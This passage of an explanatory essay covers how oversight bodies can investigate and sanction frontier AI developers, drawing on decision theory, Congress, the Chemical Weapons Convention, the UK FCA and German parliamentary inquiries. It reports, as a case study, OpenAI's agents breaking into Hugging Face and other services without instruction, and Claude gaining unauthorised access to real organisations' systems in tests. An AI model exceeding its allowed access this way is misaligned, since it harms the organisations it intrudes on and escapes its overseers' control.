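# Oversight bodies for frontier AI developers: who can open an investigation, and who can impose a sanction

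## Who is overseen, and what an oversight body can do

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do tasks as different as writing software and drafting a letter. An oversight body is any public or private institution whose job is to check the conduct of others and which can investigate them, punish them, or both. Examples include regulators, parliamentary committees, courts, and panels that companies set up to watch themselves. Frontier developers face several such bodies at once. Some can only ask questions, while a few can fine a company or keep its product off the market.

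### Frontier developers

The frontier moves every few months, so legislators who want a precise definition usually rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers whose revenue also passes a threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of California's, and presumes that models above it carry "systemic risk", though a company may argue that its own model does not. South Korea uses 10²⁶ as one of three conditions, alongside tests of severity and of whether the model is state of the art. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore meet the EU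 threshold but not the South Korean one.

Few companies develop frontier models, and Schwab and colleagues place most of the leading models in the United States and China. None of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which include Britain, Japan, Germany and India, was home to a developer above California's training-compute threshold at the end of July 2026, according to published estimates. The closest were Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, which both train and release general-purpose models but were below the threshold.

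Outsiders learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that develop them. Developers keep the training records and test logs on their own machines. A researcher can probe a released product, but developers also run models that they never release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sees the ones that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues borrow the term "detection asymmetry" for this situation, in which the developer is the one who can see a safety problem and decide whether anybody else hears of it.

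In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts. No outsider could have run that search. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like that of an employee.

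### From a warning to a penalty

A full oversight process has seven steps. Many cases end early, and many bodies lack the powers to carry out the later steps.

1. It receives a warning. This may be a complaint, a leak, a newspaper article or the company's own report of an incident.
2. It opens an inquiry. A regulator usually begins with a request for information, a formal written demand for documents or answers.
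3. It compels information. A company can answer a polite letter in part, or late. Compulsory process, which means a legally binding demand for documents, testimony or access (a subpoena, for instance), attaches legal consequences to doing so.
4. It imposes an interim measure, a temporary restriction that applies before the inquiry has reached any findings. An order to keep a model off the market while investigators work would be one.
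5. It makes findings: what happened, who was responsible, and whether they broke a rule.
6. It punishes or removes. Punishment may be a fine or a lasting restriction on what the company may do. Removal means taking a person out of an office or post against their will. A company holds no office, and the nearest equivalents are dismissing its managers or withdrawing its permission to operate.
7. It defends the decision in court, where judges may uphold it or strike it down. A determined company can often get before a judge much sooner, to fight a subpoena for example.

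The thresholds for two of these steps matter more than the rest. The opening threshold is the votes, evidence or standing (the legal right to bring the matter) needed to start an inquiry. The sanction threshold is the votes, evidence and procedure, such as a hearing, needed to impose a penalty, a restriction or a removal.

Suppose some members of a forty-member gardening club distrust its treasurer. Under the club's rules, any four members can make the committee go through the treasurer's books if they have a reason for worrying, even without proof. That is the opening threshold. The sanction threshold, for removing the treasurer, is two thirds of the members, or 27 votes, at a meeting where the treasurer has seen the accusations and findings in writing and may reply. Lawyers and political scientists call the first voting rule a submajority rule, because fewer than half of the members can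 force a step, and the second a supermajority rule, because it sets the required share of votes above one half.

The threshold for an interim measure is harder to set. Suppose the four members also want the treasurer locked out of the bank account until the committee finishes reading. If four votes are enough, a small faction can stop any officer it dislikes from doing their job, but if it takes 27, the money may be gone by the time the club meets. Where a single official decides instead, it is similarly hard to settle how much evidence the official should need before restricting someone whom no one has yet found at fault.

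### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves, could attack software. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, although no human had told them to attack it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest chronology and dates the start of the intrusion to 11 July. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intruders, and the company first made the break-in public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. Its staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.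 A week later the company added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that the unreleased model involved was an internal prototype it had never meant to publish. OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, the same day as the findings of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

By OpenAI's own account, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand the extent of the agents' unauthorised activity. A duty to report incidents helps little until the company recognises that an incident has occurred.

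Questions came quickly, at first from people who could not compel answers. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives wanted more detail, and that OpenAI had promised it without giving a date. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing. On 10 August, dozens of members of Congress, led by Greg Casar of Texas, pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to release more information, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August, but Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not handed over the logs the members had requested.

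Two senators wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, asked for answers by 24 September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry as chair of a Senate subcommittee and asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. The Deccan Chronicle reported his complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details".

By 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, had told OpenAI to preserve every record of the Hugging Face breach, according to Stan (2026), *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Such a notice preserves evidence in case someone later has the power and the will to demand it, but it does not compel the company to answer questions. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues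 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer and covers privacy policies and safeguards as well as safety incidents, so the Hugging Face breach is only part of it. At about the same time, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

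In Europe the questions came from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It had already asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor them after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why to reporters in Lisbon, and the Portuguese news site ECO reported her remarks in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Requests for information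 always come first, she said, and formal investigations remain possible.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also discussed the incident in a brief of 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones. The panel can publish such warnings but cannot make a company act on them.

Apart from the states' lawsuit, all of this activity belongs to the early steps of receiving warnings, opening inquiries and seeking information. That is roughly what one would expect a few months after an incident. So far, the affair has tested how easily oversight bodies can start an inquiry but has hardly tested what they can do with the information they obtain.

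### Bodies that can look but not act

Schwab and colleagues' survey, a working paper of August 2026, gives a rough idea of how many bodies could go further. The team read 101 documents, made up of the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills that bear on general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions, and listed the 144 public bodies named in them. They recorded whether each body holds formal enforcement powers as an institution, whether or not it currently uses them on AI. The possible codes were "yes", "limited" and "advisory only", with a separate code for a body that had only originated a bill. Forty-eight per cent had enforcement powers, 14 per cent had limited ones and 37 per cent had none.

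The 48 per cent figure makes oversight of frontier AI developers look stronger than it is. Under this coding, a data protection authority that can fine a hospital for leaking records counts as a "yes", even if it has no power over a company in San Francisco that trains models. About four in five of the 144 bodies existed before they had any role in AI, and their powers mostly cover the firms they already supervised.

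Nine of the bodies are classed as dedicated AI regulators, but five of them have no enforcement powers: Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Canada, Germany, India and Australia. Their governments set up these five to test and study models, so the high share of AI regulators without enforcement powers partly reflects a loose use of the word "regulator". Counting the bodies that evaluate AI models avoids this problem. Eleven of the jurisdictions have such a body, and only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. It can demand information, run its own evaluations and impose fines. The British institute can discover that a model is dangerous and publish that finding, but it cannot make the developer change the model.

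The coding can overstate a body's power because it records only the powers the body has on paper, not whether it has the staff or money to use them. This matters a good deal for an office as new as the European one. The coding can also understate a body's influence because it misses pressure that works without legal force. A Japanese expert told the team that companies there take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The sample excludes the United States and China, so the figures describe countries that must deal with frontier models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax.

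Rosenbacke and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at the companies. At most AI laboratories, they write, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". Governments that want to give an outsider that power will have to decide how low to set the threshold for opening an investigation and how much higher to set it for imposing a sanction. Constitutions, banking laws and company courts already set such thresholds for presidents, bank managers and company directors, at widely differing levels. How far apart should the two thresholds be, and does the answer still hold when the party under suspicion is a private company, with no public office to lose?

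## Why inquiry is made easy and punishment hard

An oversight body can err by punishing someone who did nothing wrong or by letting a real violation go. The right gap between the threshold for opening an investigation and the threshold for imposing a sanction depends on how much harm each error does and how burdensome it is to find out more before deciding.

### The cost of each mistake

Let F be the loss from a wrongful sanction, M the loss from an unpunished violation, and p the probability, on the evidence so far, that a violation took place. If the body punishes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it holds back, its expected loss is pM. Punishing is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

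p > F / (F + M)

The sanction threshold, meaning how likely guilt must be before a sanction is justified, depends only on the ratio of the loss from punishing an innocent developer (F) to the loss from failing to punish a guilty one (M). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, roughly the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that makes F ten times M, the threshold is 91 per cent.

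In an invented example, a regulator suspects a developer of breaking a safety rule. Banning the product would do 300 units of harm if the developer is innocent, and leaving the developer alone would do 100 if it is guilty. The regulator should therefore ban the product only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the developer is guilty.

Now suppose the regulator can open an inquiry first, which imposes a total burden of 1 on the regulator and the developer. The inquiry detects 90 per cent of violations and leads to false accusations against 1 per cent of innocent developers, and the regulator punishes anyone it accuses. If the developer is guilty, the inquiry saves 90 on average. If the developer is innocent, it loses 3 on average, which is 1 per cent of 300. The inquiry is therefore worth opening when 90p is greater than 3(1 − p) + 1, or when p is above about 4.3 per cent. Even if p starts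 at that threshold, an accusation raises the probability of guilt to about 80 per cent, which is enough to punish.

If an inquiry costs 10, the regulator should open it only when it thinks the chance of a violation is at least about 14 per cent. The table also includes a case in which an unpunished violation would be thirty times worse.

| Wrongful sanction (F) | Unpunished violation (M) | Cost of inquiry | Open an inquiry above | Punish above |
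|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 1 | 4.3% | 75% |
| 300 | 100 | 10 | 14% | 75% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.15% | 9% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 9% |

With M at 3,000, a 9 per cent suspicion justifies a sanction even without an inquiry. Few people would accept that as a rule for permanent punishment, because at 9 per cent about ten suspects in eleven are innocent. It is a much better argument for interim measures. Suppose a month's pause costs an innocent developer 30 and holds off the whole harm while the regulator investigates. The threshold for the pause is then 30/3,030, or about 1 per cent. (South Korea applies an immediate restriction to officials, who lose their powers the moment parliament impeaches them.)

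The problem with this argument is that M can only be estimated for a catastrophe that has not happened. Raising the estimate tenfold cuts the threshold to roughly a tenth, so whoever supplies the estimate largely determines the outcome. This is a good reason to give interim measures an expiry date.

The formula also assumes that a correct sanction averts the whole loss. If it averts only half, the sanction threshold in the first row rises from 75 to 86 per cent and the opening threshold from 4.3 to about 8 per cent. Often a sanction undoes none of the harm already done. A fine on OpenAI, for example, would not undo the break-in at Hugging Face. The formula further assumes that a deserved sanction does society no harm, and that F and M can be weighed on the same scale even though a company's owners bear most of F and strangers bear most of M.

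The 90 per cent catch rate is the most doubtful figure, because it depends on investigators seeing the records that matter. If they have to rely on whatever the company chooses to send and catch only 30 per cent of violations, the threshold for opening an inquiry nearly triples, to about 12 per cent, so weak investigative powers make inquiries less worth opening.

### When to continue and when to drop a case

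Most legal systems split a case into more than two stages, and at each stage somebody decides whether to drop it or spend more on it. *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow 2013) works out when each choice is best for society. For decisions about future conduct, such as licences and merger approvals, its answer closely resembles the arithmetic above. Continuing is worthwhile when the expected gain from stopping harmful conduct exceeds the cost of continuing plus the expected loss from stopping harmless conduct by mistake.

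Punishment for past conduct is more complicated because people adjust their behaviour to what they expect the law to do. Kaplow's test for continuing a case is:

deterrence gain > chilling cost + continuation costs

The deterrence gain comes from harmful acts that people now decide against. The chilling cost comes from harmless acts that people also avoid for fear of an investigation or a mistaken penalty. Continuation costs are the time and money both sides spend on the next stage.

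Kaplow illustrates deterrence with a rule that raises the expected cost of a harmful act from 50 to 60. The change affects only people who stand to gain between 50 and 60 from the act, since people with less to gain were already deterred and people with more to gain will still go ahead. If hardly anyone falls in that range, pursuing more cases deters few people, however strong the evidence in each.

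He also warns that once deterrence matters, the best rule for the final decision is not a fixed probability of guilt. If a regulator is so effective that almost nobody breaks its rules, most of the suspects who still come before it are innocent. Few cases then reach a 75 per cent probability of guilt, so the regulator almost stops punishing. Companies notice, and the violations return. A 75 per cent threshold suits a decision about a single suspect better than a policy that thousands of people will anticipate.

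Kaplow found that requiring stronger evidence at each successive stage, as lawyers commonly assume one should, is often sensible but by no means always. By the end of a trial, both sides have already spent the money and a finding of liability requires no further proceedings, so in some cases it could make sense to demand stronger evidence for holding a trial than for finding liability. Low opening thresholds work best when the first steps are cheap and reveal a lot. Kaplow gives the examples of a few illuminating documents or witnesses, and compares the process to medicine, where a doctor starts with simple tests and orders expensive ones only if the results justify them.

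Making investigations easy to open also helps regulators get information. American courts face an awkward choice when the defendant in a lawsuit holds the evidence. If a bare allegation is enough to get at the defendant's files, groundless suits become an expensive nuisance. If plaintiffs must first show detailed evidence, some with good cases will never see the files that would prove them. Many government agencies avoid this problem because, as Kaplow observes, they can demand information from a target with little or no preliminary showing. A regulator that had to prove misconduct before asking for a developer's test logs might, like those plaintiffs, never see the evidence it needed.

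Making investigations easy to open cannot make up for sanctions that nobody can impose. Kaplow points out that if almost every case will fail at a later stage, the money spent on the earlier stages may be largely wasted. The expense of answering an inquiry deters some violators, but it discourages innocent companies too. This is a concern for bodies that can study frontier models but have no power to act on the results, although publishing a damaging finding may still influence customers or legislators.

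### Who can start an inquiry

The thresholds discussed so far depend on evidence. In a parliament or on a board, the threshold for opening an inquiry is usually a number of votes. The argument for keeping it low is that if an inquiry needs the majority's consent, a governing party with something to hide will block it.

*Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) examines rules that let a minority act, such as one that lets four members of a gardening club have the treasurer's books checked. Scholars had paid much more attention to supermajority rules. Under the United States Constitution, a fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can force a roll-call vote, which puts each member's vote on the public record. That fifth can't decide the outcome, but it can make the others vote in the open, a purpose that Vermeule's subtitle, *Forcing Accountability Upon Majorities*, describes well.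 Another of his examples is the discharge rule of the House of Representatives, which at various times has let a set minority of members pull a bill out of a committee that had not acted on it.

Similarly, four of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, but it normally takes five to decide it. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry.

There is a practical reason to let a minority open an inquiry but not impose a sanction. If two minorities each demand an inquiry, both inquiries can go ahead. But if a quarter of the members could dismiss a minister, another quarter could reinstate her the next day. Final decisions therefore need a rule that only one side can satisfy at a time. A mistaken demand for an inquiry also does less harm. It wastes time and causes embarrassment, but the majority can still reject the inquiry's conclusions,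 whereas a mistaken dismissal removes someone from office.

Congress has a rule of this kind for information, but it is of little use against a company. The Seven Member Statute, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), entitles any seven members of the main House oversight committee to request information from executive agencies without waiting for the chair or the majority. It does not cover private developers. When dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI for its logs in August 2026, their number brought them publicity but no legal right to the documents.

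### Patrols and alarms

Somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can vote for an inquiry. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agencies for it. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list those means as access to information, standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and help in organising.

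Patrols are expensive, and one that finds nothing wrong uses time Congress could have spent elsewhere. Alarms leave most of the watching to people who already have a reason to watch. McCubbins and Schwartz used this difference to answer critics who took the shortage of patrols as proof that Congress had abandoned oversight. They argued that a legislature that waits for complaints may be using its time sensibly. But Congress also does a lot of oversight that no complaint prompted, which the theory does not explain well.

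The threshold for opening an investigation largely determines how well a reporting system works. If it is too high, people stop reporting because nothing follows, and if it is too low, officials spend too much time on unfounded reports.

Fire-alarm oversight also depends on outsiders being able to see the problem. A farmer knows when an agency has refused her a subsidy, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a frontier developer. Hugging Face could raise the alarm only because the agents had broken into its own systems. Oversight bodies therefore need patrols as well as complaints, through routine inspections or embedded evaluators, and employees who can report safely.

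### Raising the pressure by degrees

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of responses for a regulator that has found a problem. Persuasion is at the base and should settle most cases. The next levels are warning letters, civil penalties and criminal prosecution, with suspension and finally withdrawal of the company's licence at the top. The regulator starts low, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate and comes back down when it complies.

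Persuasion works better, in their view, when both sides know that the regulator could impose its most severe sanction. If a regulator's only sanction is to close the company, the company can ignore the threat, because it knows that closing a large employer over a late report would be absurd. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator credible threats. They also allow the grounds required for a sanction to rise with its severity. Slight evidence or a small fault justifies a warning, and only a grave or repeated violation justifies withdrawing a licence.

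The pyramid suits companies that deal with the same regulator year after year and commit faults they can repair. It is less suited to a single violation that does irreversible damage, since the regulator may have no later chance to escalate. In such cases, the regulator needs permission to start higher up the pyramid, at least with a temporary restriction. It also needs a severe final sanction, such as withdrawing a licence, but most countries do not require developers to hold one.

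### Inspections that go ahead unless someone stops them

A voting rule sets the number of votes needed and a default, which is what happens if that number isn't reached. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how much the default matters. Any member state that suspects a breach may request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, including a private factory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons runs the inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41 members of its Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The council may stop an inspection only on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

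Blocking an inspection under the convention takes three quarters of the 41 members, or 31 votes. This favours the accuser, because any eleven members can guarantee that the inspection goes ahead by abstaining or staying away. If the convention had instead required 31 votes to approve an inspection, eleven members could have protected the accused by abstaining.

A single government can request a challenge inspection, which is formally one of the lowest thresholds for opening an investigation in international law, but no government has ever requested one.

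The voting rule removed only one obstacle. The requesting government still has to accuse another state by name, and explaining its suspicion may expose its intelligence sources. Inspectors can wait up to 108 hours after they arrive before getting inside the site's perimeter, and the host may restrict what they see to protect secrets unrelated to the convention. If they find nothing, the accused state will claim they have cleared it. It may also respond with a request of its own.

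Governments also have less dramatic options than challenge inspections. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned, 45 states used another part of the same article of the convention to send Russia written questions in 2021. In normal years the organisation also carries out more than two hundred routine inspections of chemical plants, which imply no accusation. The longer challenge inspections go unused, the more serious an accusation the first request will seem.

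No state has requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have kept states honest, or governments may be afraid to request one. Both explanations fit equally well, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributes.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, punishment is harder to start than a challenge inspection, yet members have suspended a state's rights and have never carried out a challenge inspection. If members cannot reach consensus, suspending a state's rights requires two thirds of those voting. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, after other investigations had found that its air force used chemical weapons. Designers of an AI oversight body who hope to encourage inquiries would need to consider the consequences someone faces for requesting one, as well as the number of votes required.

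### When the inquiry is the punishment

The case for a low opening threshold depends on inquiries imposing little burden, but they may burden the target heavily. Kaplow himself notes that continuing a meritless investigation can ruin lives and destroy the value of a business. When American competition authorities demand more information about a merger and then file a challenge, that often settles the matter, because the companies may abandon the deal before a court makes even a preliminary ruling.

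The United States once made it easy to open investigations of senior officials, but later abandoned the approach. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a law in 1978 that provided for prosecutors, later called independent counsels, whom the president could not easily dismiss. When the attorney general, who heads the Justice Department, received specific and credible information that a senior official had committed a crime, the department had up to 90 days to conduct a preliminary investigation. Under the version in force for most of the law's life, the attorney general then had to ask a panel of three judges to appoint a counsel unless there were no reasonable grounds to investigate further, so the default was to proceed, as with challenge inspections.

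Kaplow's analysis helps to identify a flaw in the design. The attorney general could not issue subpoenas or use a grand jury during the preliminary investigation, so the law ruled out some of the quickest ways to resolve a weak suspicion and pushed doubtful cases on to the most expensive stage.

One of those cases reached the Supreme Court in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Alexia Morrison, an independent counsel, was investigating whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, had given misleading testimony to Congress. The court upheld the independent counsel law by seven votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing mainly that the Constitution leaves prosecution to the president, but he also described the law's effect on the person investigated. An ordinary prosecutor has many cases and a limited budget, and so has reason to drop the weak ones, whereas an independent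 counsel has a staff and, in Scalia's words, "nothing else to do but to investigate you". Morrison eventually closed the case without charging Olson.

Later investigations bore Scalia out. In 1995 David Barrett began to investigate whether Henry Cisneros, the housing secretary, had lied to the FBI about payments to a former mistress. Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 1999 and paid a $10,000 fine. Barrett's office carried on until 2006 and spent more than $20 million. Kenneth Starr's inquiry into President Bill Clinton began with a land deal in Arkansas and expanded to cover an affair in the White House. In 1999 Starr himself told the Senate not to renew the law, and Congress let it lapse that June.

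In terms of the earlier example, the cost of the inquiry was far above 1, and nobody could estimate it when the inquiry opened. But a high threshold for opening an inquiry would not have stopped Barrett from spending eleven years on a case that had met it, because the law did not limit what happened after the opening. The Justice Department regulations that replaced the law let the attorney general decide whether to appoint a special counsel and what that counsel may investigate. This controls the cost, but it also returns the decision to a member of the administration that may be under suspicion, which is the problem Congress set out to solve in 1978.

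Britain's dispute was over naming companies under investigation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, names a firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed to do so whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. The FCA argued that publicity would encourage witnesses to come forward, warn customers and show other firms what conduct concerned it. The first version of the plan would have given a firm one business day's notice before it was named.

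Banks, their trade associations, ministers and a House of Lords committee objected strongly to the FCA's proposal to announce investigations when it judged that doing so was in the public interest. A listed company could lose customers and much of its share price on the day of the announcement, while most FCA investigations end without any action against the firm. In November 2024 the FCA offered to give firms ten days' notice before an announcement and promised to weigh the effect on them. Critics were not satisfied, and in March 2025 the FCA dropped the general public-interest test. It kept some narrower changes, such as confirming an investigation that the firm or another authority has already made public.

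Much of the protest against the FCA's plan to publicise more of its investigations came from firms that stood to benefit from secrecy, and the FCA dropped the plan before anyone could measure the harm. The objection still has force, because customers who hear that the regulator is investigating a bank do not wait for the findings before reacting. The FCA kept its full power to open investigations.

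### Keeping inquiries cheap

In the example with F at 300 and M at 100, an inquiry is not worth opening at any level of suspicion if its harm exceeds about 67, and the regulator does better to decide on what it already knows. Below 67, a more harmful inquiry raises the opening threshold, but the regulator still has reason to investigate before punishing. An oversight body that wants to keep its opening threshold low therefore has to limit the harm its inquiries cause.

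Confidentiality is the strongest protection for a target's reputation. The FCA can open an investigation on fairly slight evidence partly because the public seldom hears about it. But witnesses who do not know about an inquiry cannot contribute to it, and a regulator that drops a case in private never has to explain why. A sensible compromise is to keep the opening of an investigation confidential and publish the outcome later, with exceptions where people need a warning to protect themselves. For a company as closely watched as OpenAI, an investigation may not stay confidential for long.

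Limits on scope deal with the Starr problem. The body can write down at the start which suspected violation it is investigating, and require a fresh decision before the inquiry moves on to another. It can also investigate in stages, asking for a few key records before it demands everything. Kaplow shows that this saves less than one might expect, because some work must be done twice. In his example, a single large stage costs 10 and two smaller ones cost 6 each, so dropping the case halfway saves 4. Stages are worthwhile if enough cases prove groundless by the halfway point, which is most likely when the opening threshold is low. A narrow scope can also hide a wider problem. An investigator confined to the Hugging Face break-in would have had no authority to pursue the intrusions into four other services that OpenAI disclosed a week later.

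Time limits would have stopped Barrett years earlier, but they also give a company that holds the evidence a reason to withhold it until the inquiry expires. The usual remedy is to pause the time limit while a demand for information remains unanswered, and to let investigators ask for more time if they can show someone outside the inquiry what they have found so far.

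## Germany: a quarter of parliament can force an inquiry

A quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, can require the house to set up a committee of inquiry. This rule is in Article 44 of the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949. The sociologist Max Weber had already argued in 1918 that a parliamentary minority should be able to investigate the government without the majority's consent, and a year later the Weimar constitution gave that right to a fifth of the members.

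Most committees look into misgovernment or the conduct of politicians, according to the Bundestag's *Committees of inquiry established in accordance with Article 44*. There have been at least 49 since 1949, not counting inquiries by the Defence Committee, which can turn itself into a committee of inquiry. The list in the Bundestag's *Untersuchungsausschüsse* (2016) had reached number 44 by July 2016, and its *Untersuchungsausschüsse* (2022) adds three for 2017 to 2021. The following term brought two more, the second on the closure of the last nuclear power stations, as bluewin's *Committee of Inquiry looks into German nuclear phase-out* reported.

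### From the request to the evidence

The Inquiry Committees Act (Bundestag, 2001) prevents most of the ways a hostile majority could undermine an inquiry it cannot block. If a quarter of the members request an inquiry, the Bundestag must set up the committee without delay. It may change the subject of the inquiry only if the members who requested it agree. If the majority thinks part of the request is unconstitutional, it may leave that part out, but the minority can then challenge the omission in the Federal Constitutional Court.

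That last provision can let the majority block an inquiry. In 2023 the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), then in opposition with more than a quarter of the seats, asked for an inquiry into how Hamburg's tax authorities had treated a private bank when Olaf Scholz, who had since become chancellor, was the city's mayor. The governing parties voted the request down, arguing that the Bundestag may not investigate a state's tax office. The CDU/CSU went to court, but the parliamentary term ended in 2025 without an inquiry.

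Committee seats reflect the strength of the parties, so the government's supporters normally have a majority there too. The Act therefore repeats the quarter rule inside the committee. A quarter of its members can require it to take a piece of evidence, unless the evidence is inadmissible or unobtainable. They can also call an extra meeting, or have the committee appoint an investigator to collect and sort documents for up to six months. Choosing the investigator takes a two-thirds vote, as does disallowing a question to a witness.

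If the majority refuses to take the evidence anyway, a quarter of the committee can ask an investigating judge at the Federal Court of Justice to decide. HRR-Strafrecht, an online journal of criminal law, reproduces one such order from 2018, in the inquiry into the lorry attack on a Berlin Christmas market. The majority had rejected requests for files held by the interior ministry and the chancellery. The judge told the committee to vote again, and required the majority to approve the requests if a quarter of the members still supported them.

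These powers apply to private companies. Anyone who holds potential evidence must hand it over on request, unless the information is so personal that disclosure would be unreasonable. The committee can impose a fine of up to €10,000 on anyone who refuses. That is trivial for a large company, but at the request of a quarter of the committee, the investigating judge can also have documents seized or order up to six months' detention for a person who refuses. If the government refuses to produce files, the dispute goes to the Constitutional Court.

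An inquiry committee must exclude the public when it discusses a company's trade secret whose exposure would do disproportionate harm, and its members may not reveal business secrets they learn. Witnesses may decline to answer questions that could expose them to prosecution.

Every inquiry also has a deadline, because a committee ends with the parliament that created it. The committee on the rescue of the bank Hypo Real Estate started work in April 2009, with an election due in September. It held 23 meetings in five months and closed with a status report.

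The committee ends its inquiry by writing a report. The committee cannot fine anyone for the misconduct it has found, dismiss a minister or order a company to change its practices, and under Article 44 the courts remain free to judge the same facts differently. Of the thirteen inquiries that finished between 1990 and mid-2016, ten ended with the Bundestag simply taking note of the result, according to the handbook.

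### Removing a president

A quarter of the Bundestag, 158 of its present 630 members, can also move to impeach the federal president, a largely ceremonial head of state, under Article 61 of the Basic Law. The grounds are a wilful breach of the constitution or of a federal law. If two thirds of the members, or 420, vote for impeachment, the Constitutional Court tries the charge. Under the court's own statute, six of the eight judges on the panel must find against the president before the court can declare the office forfeited. The court may bar the president from acting while the case is pending. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, can bring a charge by the same fractions.

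A quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry. They can also ask for an impeachment, but that only leads to a vote, which they will probably lose.

Neither chamber has impeached a president. President Christian Wulff resigned in February 2012, the day after prosecutors asked the Bundestag to lift his immunity over favours he had allegedly accepted, and a court acquitted him two years later. The contrast between 49 inquiries and no impeachments means little, because German presidents have little power to abuse and Article 61 does not apply to the chancellor or ministers. The Bundestag can replace the chancellor at any time by an ordinary majority of its members, and the chancellor can have ministers dismissed.

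In the United States it is harder to convict an official than to charge one. A simple majority of the House of Representatives can impeach a president, judge or other federal official. The Senate, rather than a court, then decides the case, and conviction requires two thirds of the members present. By the end of 2024 the House had impeached 21 people, one of them (Donald Trump) twice, and the Senate had convicted eight, all of them judges. In Trump's second trial 57 of 100 senators voted to convict, ten too few. An American majority party can therefore bring a charge alone and still fail to get a conviction, whereas in Germany government and opposition would usually have to agree before a case reached a judge.

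### When the opposition falls short of a quarter

The opposition that the one-quarter threshold is meant to protect changes size at every election. Until 2009 the two big parties, the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), each had enough seats to demand an inquiry alone, so whenever one governed without the other, the opposition could reliably force one. Difficulties arose when both were in government or when the opposition split.

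| Election | Members | A quarter | Opposition seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 614 | 154 | Free Democrats 61, Left 54, Greens 51 |
| 2013 | 631 | 158 | Left 64, Greens 63 |
| 2017 | 709 | 178 | AfD 94, Free Democrats 80, Left 69, Greens 67 |
| 2025 | 630 | 158 | AfD 152, Greens 85, Left 64, one independent-minded regional party 1 |

After the 2005 election, the free-market Free Democrats, the Greens and the socialist Left had 166 seats between them. No two of them could reach the 154 needed to force an inquiry, so each could block an inquiry the other two wanted. They still agreed on two, one of them into the foreign intelligence service.

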